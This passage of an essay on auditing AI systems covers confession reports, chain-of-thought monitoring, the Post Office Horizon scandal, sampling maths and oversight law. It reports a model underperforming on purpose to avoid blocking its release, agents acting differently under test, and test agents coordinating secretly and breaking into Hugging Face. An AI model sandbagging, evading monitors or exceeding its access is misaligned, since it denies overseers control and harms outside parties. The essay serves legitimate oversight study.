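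Most of the missed violations came from genuine confusion, and a model cannot report a mistake it has not detected. Confessions also cover only what the report asks for, and Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly but leave out what nobody thought to ask about. In one test, the trained model admitted giving wrong answers but often did not say that it gave them to stay below a score that would have prevented its release. All these results come from OpenAI, which describes the method as a proof of concept.

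Asking a model for a report may achieve much less than also training it to be honest in that report. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied models that were prompted to write a structured record along with their answer. The record mirrored the answer, so it was a poor independent check on it.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read this reasoning for signs of misconduct that the answer conceals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

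A model's written reasoning gives overseers an opportunity to detect its plans, because a model cannot do a sufficiently hard task without writing down intermediate steps. A plan that needs many steps is therefore likely to leave traces, while a simple one may leave none. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises why this opportunity is fragile: developers might change the rewards used in training, or build models that reason in numbers instead of words. The paper proposes tracking how easy the written reasoning is to follow and how much of the path to the answer it covers.

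If developers score a model's reasoning during training, they bring back the problem with human feedback, since the model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable. Leaving the reasoning unscored keeps it more informative, but then nothing rewards the model for making it complete or honest. Barak and colleagues therefore treat confessions and visible reasoning as complementary. In their preliminary comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though in some tests the confessions helped.

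Monitoring also has to continue for as long as people use the model, and OpenAI says this takes significant computing power for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what developers would need to show before they could argue from a model's visible reasoning that it is safe. The model would have to keep reasoning in text that others can monitor, or developers would have to train another model to translate its reasoning into such text. Developers would also need evidence that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down.

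## How can a system be audited when it keeps the records?

Confessions and written reasoning are evidence that a system produces about itself, and its developer decides who may read them. An outside auditor must first find out whether such records are complete and true. This problem is older than AI and can arise with software that doesn't learn or have aims. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of innocent people based on computerized accounting records that the defendants had no good way to challenge.

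### The Post Office and its Horizon software

The Post Office began installing Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed managers called sub-postmasters ran most branches. Their staff entered each sale, payment and withdrawal at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock. If the total was less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office told her to make up the difference.

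Some of the money that Horizon recorded as missing had never existed. In 2015, staff at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. When the screen did not clear, they pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed that the branch should hold £24,000 more than had been delivered.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that the version of Horizon used until 2010 could show losses or gains that were "illusory rather than real", and that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew this or should have known it. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". According to Fenland Citizen's *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, some employees also knew of bugs in the next version of Horizon.

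A sub-postmaster could print reports, but she could not examine the full transaction data or Fujitsu's log of known errors. Fujitsu staff could also change her branch's accounts remotely without her knowledge, as the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019).

The courts made her position worse. English law once required anyone relying on computer records in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence otherwise. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, with only 50 to 60 people escaping conviction. Other counts put convictions at just over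 700.

The High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the software. Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report* recounts that public anger after a television drama about the case led to legislation in 2024 that exonerated the other people convicted.

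The Inquiry has not yet published its full account of how this happened. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the five remaining volumes were "some months away", partly because he must first let the people he criticises respond. According to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*, the evidence comprises 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses and more than 270,000 documents.

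Horizon is a severe case of non-verifiability. A sub-postmaster knew she had not taken the money but could not prove it to a court. The family and the piano teacher also lacked proof, but in the Horizon case the accuser held the records that might have settled the dispute. The two sides also did not agree on Horizon's figure, whereas Babbage had wanted factory machines to produce counts that both sides accepted.

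### When two records disagree

A shortfall shows only that the cash and the software's figure differ, not which is wrong. The British grocers' staff corrected the stock records when they did not match the shelves, whereas the Post Office made the sub-postmaster pay until the cash matched Horizon's figure.

When theft is rare, even very accurate software can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose that in one year 5 out of 10,000 sub-postmasters steal a large sum, and that Horizon wrongly shows a large shortfall in 10 other branches. Its figures are right for 99.9% of branches, but only 5 of the 15 shortfalls are thefts. A court that presumes the software is working treats all 15 as thefts. To judge these cases more accurately, the court needs to know how often the software fails, which it can learn from the error log.

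### Deterring people and repairing programs

Audits of people work partly by deterrence. Suppose an employee can gain *g* by making a false report, faces an audit with probability *p*, and pays a penalty *F* if the audit exposes her. If she cares only about money, she will report honestly when

*pF* > *g*.

If an employee gains 500 from a false report and the penalty for being caught is 10,000, auditing just over 5% of reports is enough to deter false ones, even though most employees are never audited. If audits expose only half of the false reports they examine, the share has to be just over 10%.

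Audits cannot deter a program such as the one that orders 20 units too many, so they are useful only if they find the fault and somebody repairs it.

Repair lasts in a way that deterrence does not. If a check costs 25 and prevents a loss of 20 that day, checking every day costs more than it saves. But a single check that leads to a permanent repair pays for itself on the second day. If 500 shops run the same program, the supplier can also repair all 500 copies at once, whereas catching one dishonest employee changes how the other 499 behave only if it makes them afraid of being caught.

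An audit has no benefit if nobody acts on what it finds. Fujitsu's engineers recorded many of Horizon's errors, but the sub-postmasters and the courts did not learn of them.

Deterrence still matters for the people around a program, because a vendor can lose money by hiding a fault and a manager can lose her job. United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* argues that responsibility has to stay with people and institutions, because an algorithm has no career or reputation to lose. It also recommends that auditors ask what a system is optimising and who benefits, as well as whether it does what its designers intended. Those questions would catch the ordering program whose only objective is to keep the shelf from emptying.

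Surprise checks on ordinary work are useful for overseeing AI agents that behave differently when they detect a test, even if no penalty could deter them. An agent can't behave well only during checks if it can't tell when they are happening.

### How many records should an auditor examine?

An auditor rarely has time to read everything, so she takes a sample. Suppose that 1% of a system's records are wrong and that each record she draws is independent of the others. The chance that *n* records contain no error is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, she needs

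0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which means that *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1. She therefore needs 299 records.

| Share of records that are wrong | Records needed | Records needed if she recognises only half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of records she needs to check is about three divided by the error rate. That number hardly depends on how many records the system holds, so 299 is enough for a hundred thousand records or ten million.

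If an auditor finds no errors in 299 records, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. But in a system that handles ten million transactions a month, an error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100,000 mistakes a month.

The calculation also fails if errors come in clusters. Suppose one branch in 100 has a faulty terminal that corrupts all its records. An auditor who takes her 299 records from only ten branches has a 9.6% chance of finding a corrupted record, because her sample amounts to only ten independent tests.

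The calculation fails if the system chooses the sample. A system with 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are wrong, could supply 299 correct ones every time. A larger sample would not help unless it had more than 99,000 records. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if the system sends auditors only the transactions that finished normally and so leaves out those that most need checking.

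### Records that the system cannot rewrite

An auditor can prevent some of this by choosing the record numbers herself. If they are consecutive, a gap shows that a record is missing. She can also have the system send a copy of each record to an outside body as soon as it creates the record, so that any later change to the original leaves a mismatch.

A cheaper method is to give each entry a short code that a computer calculates from the entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry would change every later code. An auditor who kept only the latest code could detect the change by recalculating the codes, though she might not be able to tell what the original entry was.

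These methods protect a record after the system has made it, but they do not show that it was true. In Dalmellington, all four deliveries would have appeared in a perfectly preserved log. To find the error, an auditor would have needed evidence from outside the log, such as a record of the cash somebody actually packed.

AI agents are in some ways easier to audit than human agents. Kolt points out that developers can build them to record their activities automatically and in detail, and can run experiments on them that would be impossible with humans. He describes a proposal in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) to combine logs with real-time monitoring and agent identifiers, which indicate that a particular AI agent took part in a transaction.

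Identifiers for AI agents allow an auditor to compare records that different parties keep. Suppose a shop's AI agent buys from a wholesaler. If the agent's log lists 40 orders and the wholesaler has 43 under the agent's identifier, three are missing from the log. The auditor could not make this comparison if the agent could leave out its identifier or use another agent's. An agent may also create other agents to help it, so the identifiers would need to show which agent created which. A drawback of detailed logs is that they can contain a lot of private information about the people the agent deals with.

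### What should the auditor be allowed to see?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's internals, including its parameters and activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developers built and tested the model. Horizon shows what each kind of access can add, although it was not a learned model.

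| Access | What an auditor of an AI model can do | Equivalent for Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Test chosen inputs and examine the outputs | Enter test transactions at a counter |
| Internals | Examine activations, search for inputs that cause failures, retrain the model to reveal hidden abilities | Read and run the code |
| Development records | Read documentation, training data and the developer's own test results | Read Fujitsu's log of known errors |

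Suppose a Horizon bug affected one transaction in 100,000. An auditor with access only to the counter would need to enter about 300,000 test transactions to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. With access to the error log, she might find it in an afternoon. Fujitsu's error records were central to the High Court's findings in 2019.

Casper and colleagues argue that query-only audits of AI models have a similar weakness. A language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, and the harmful ones may be rare. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate which changes to an input would bring the model closer to a failure, instead of guessing. She can also learn more about why the model failed, which helps the developer repair it.

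Developers have reason to worry that an auditor with this much access might leak a valuable model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises, or test the model's internals through an interface without receiving a copy. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but leave the company in control of the equipment, so the auditor would also need a way to confirm that she was testing the model that customers use.

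Dowding and Taylor are less hopeful about access to internals, because even experts cannot follow how a complex model works. They suggest borrowing social science's audit study, in which researchers randomly vary one feature of an input and see how the results change. In the best-known example, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent American employers fictional résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Without needing to know the employers' reasoning or hiring policies, they found that applicants with stereotypically white names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer than those with stereotypically Black names.

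Query access is enough for such a study because the researchers know what to vary. They cannot test a feature they have not thought of, and they would probably miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 cases. An auditor who suspects a particular bias can therefore learn a lot from queries alone, but one looking for unsuspected problems needs the development records. Those records are also easier to interpret than activations, because people wrote many of them for other people to read.

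### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

An incident in July 2026 showed how much an outsider can learn from a developer's internal records. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

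METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring worked, not stealing the answers.

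Hugging Face's records could reveal a break-in, but they could hardly show how many agents had cooperated or why. That information was in OpenAI's records. Query-only tests would not have shown it either, because questioning a single agent would not reproduce a conversation among 1,200. However, the public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, whose records OpenAI did not keep.

A random sample of the messages would have helped an investigator estimate how common something was, but would have been a poor way to find out how it started. A sample of 299 messages would very probably include an example of anything that occurred in 1% of all messages. But it would have only a 0.4% chance of including one particular message, such as the one in which an agent first proposed the attack.

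METR's conclusion about motive is less certain than its counts, because what an agent writes may misrepresent the computation behind its actions. The investigation followed a public incident that gave OpenAI strong reasons to cooperate, so it does not show that an auditor would get the same access when nothing has visibly gone wrong and an audit could still prevent harm.

### Trusting institutions instead of machines

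Most people will never read or carry out an audit, and Dowding and Taylor argue that they don't need to. They distinguish dyadic trust, which depends on what two parties know about each other, from institution-based trust, which depends on the rules and organisations around them. Someone who buys a coffee from a stranger relies on food safety standards, fair trading laws and the café's need to compete with others. An airline passenger relies on similar arrangements for aircraft design and maintenance, without understanding either.

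On this view, users of an algorithm need an evaluation of it more than an explanation. Specialists could test several systems and publish a rating or a simple pass or fail, as product reviewers and certification bodies do. Users could then choose between the systems, even though they would know little more about how they work. They could also learn from one another's experience with competing systems. Governments could help by requiring companies to publish performance figures and admit outside auditors.

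The argument is persuasive for ordinary consumer products, where people can see some of the results and switch to a rival. It is harder to apply when a rating must reflect each user's own preferences. Dowding and Taylor accept that information for a general audience will have limited value here, and suggest showing users what other systems would have decided in their case.

The Horizon case shows a more serious limit. The sub-postmasters faced institutions including a state-owned company, a large supplier and the criminal courts, each of which relied on the others' belief that the software worked. A sub-postmaster also could not choose a competing system and keep her branch. Dowding and Taylor confine their argument to users who have at least some say in whether or how an algorithm is adopted. Suspects, job applicants and others without that say cannot put pressure on a vendor by going elsewhere,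 so they depend much more on a legal right to challenge the records.

### When nobody can punish the agent

Kolt reaches a similar conclusion about the need for institutions by examining how agency law applies to AI agents. He argues that the usual remedies are much less effective when people apply them to the agent itself.

Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that making an AI agent value its own resources, so that it responds to fines and bonuses, would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Incentives also address the wrong problem when an agent fails through incompetence. A customer-service agent that misstates the refund policy in an unfamiliar case needs better information or training, which a bonus would not supply.

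AI agents are difficult to monitor because they can work too fast, and in too many places, for people to follow. Developers are therefore exploring whether other AI systems can serve as monitors. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of tasks and a monitor misses 10% of those mistakes, 0.1% of tasks end in undetected harm. If the monitor shares the agent's blind spots and misses 70%, the figure is 0.7%. Kolt warns that such monitors could fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and that people might trust the agents more because the monitors are there. Somebody else also has to stop the misconduct that a monitor identifies, even if the monitor is perfect.

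Enforcement against a human agent can mean dismissal, a fine, prison or a damaged reputation. If designers made an AI agent value its freedom so that prison would deter it, they would also give it a reason to resist shutdown. An AI system can still be dismissed, but this can be expensive when people have come to depend on it. The Post Office, for example, was still using Horizon in 2026, seven years after the High Court's judgment.

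Kolt therefore proposes to concentrate on making AI agents visible, through logs, identifiers and access for auditors, and on holding people liable for the harm the agents do. Liability compensates victims and gives developers and users a reason to take care. But many companies may contribute to one agent, and each can blame another. A developer might say the customer gave bad instructions, while the customer says the model misinterpreted good ones. Without a record of what each did, a court would struggle to divide the blame.

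The Horizon case suggests that liability is a weak deterrent when it comes late. *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, reports payments of more than £1.7 billion to over 14,000 people by the end of September 2026. Taxpayers have funded most of this, not the managers who defended the software. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that detectives have interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects under caution. They hope to have files ready for charging decisions by late 2027 or early 2028, at least 12 years after the last convictions. A manager deciding in 2005 whether to disclose a bug would have had little reason to fear these consequences.

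### Legal powers and voluntary promises

Besides addressing the people who oversee high-risk systems in Article 14, the EU's AI Act lets officials examine companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It may ask for access through an ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code.

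These powers cover both querying a model and inspecting its internals, as Casper and colleagues recommend. The Commission can investigate when it sees a reason, but it does not have to audit every model at regular intervals, so deterrence depends on how often it uses its powers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If the company thinks it has a 5% chance of being caught and fined the full amount, its expected penalty is €30 million, which may be less than it would lose by delaying a profitable model.

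Six companies have promised to accept outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

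Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside each company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI had pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator could see development records as people create them, without waiting for an incident or relying on a sample the company had prepared. However, she might come to share the staff's assumptions or hesitate to criticise people she works with every day.

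A voluntary promise can still be useful, since a company that publicly breaks it may lose customers and staff. But an evaluator whose access depends on the company's consent is in a weak position just when she finds something damaging. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses to hand over documents, whereas an embedded evaluator without legal backing can only complain or resign.

### Who pays the auditor?

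An auditor has interests of her own, so penalties can deter her even though they can't deter the program. Suppose a company pays her 100,000 a year and would replace her if she published a critical report. If a false clean report has a 2% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost her 1 million, her expected penalty is 20,000, so she does better financially by approving the system. She is also an agent with private information, and the public can't easily check her work.

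In 2012, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to examine sub-postmasters' complaints. A year later, they reported that they had found no system-wide problem with Horizon so far, but that defects had affected 76 branches. They later complained that the Post Office was withholding documents, and it ended their contract in 2015. Their findings were useful, so an audit can have value even when the audited company pays for it, but the Post Office had the power to end the investigation.

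The people who rely on a system could pay instead. Dowding and Taylor expect this to work for consumer products, funded by fees, subscriptions or advertising. It works less well when the users are few or poor and the evidence is expensive to obtain. The 555 people who sued the Post Office settled for £57.75 million in 2019, but about £46 million of that went to their legal and funding costs.

A third arrangement separates auditors' pay from their findings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them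 from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution.

A similar fund could pay for AI audits, perhaps from a levy on developers. But the Gujarat auditors could take their own readings at the chimney, and others could repeat them, whereas much of what an AI auditor needs exists only on the developer's computers. Even if the developer neither chooses nor pays her, she will need a right to see those records, and the developer must not be able to withdraw that right.
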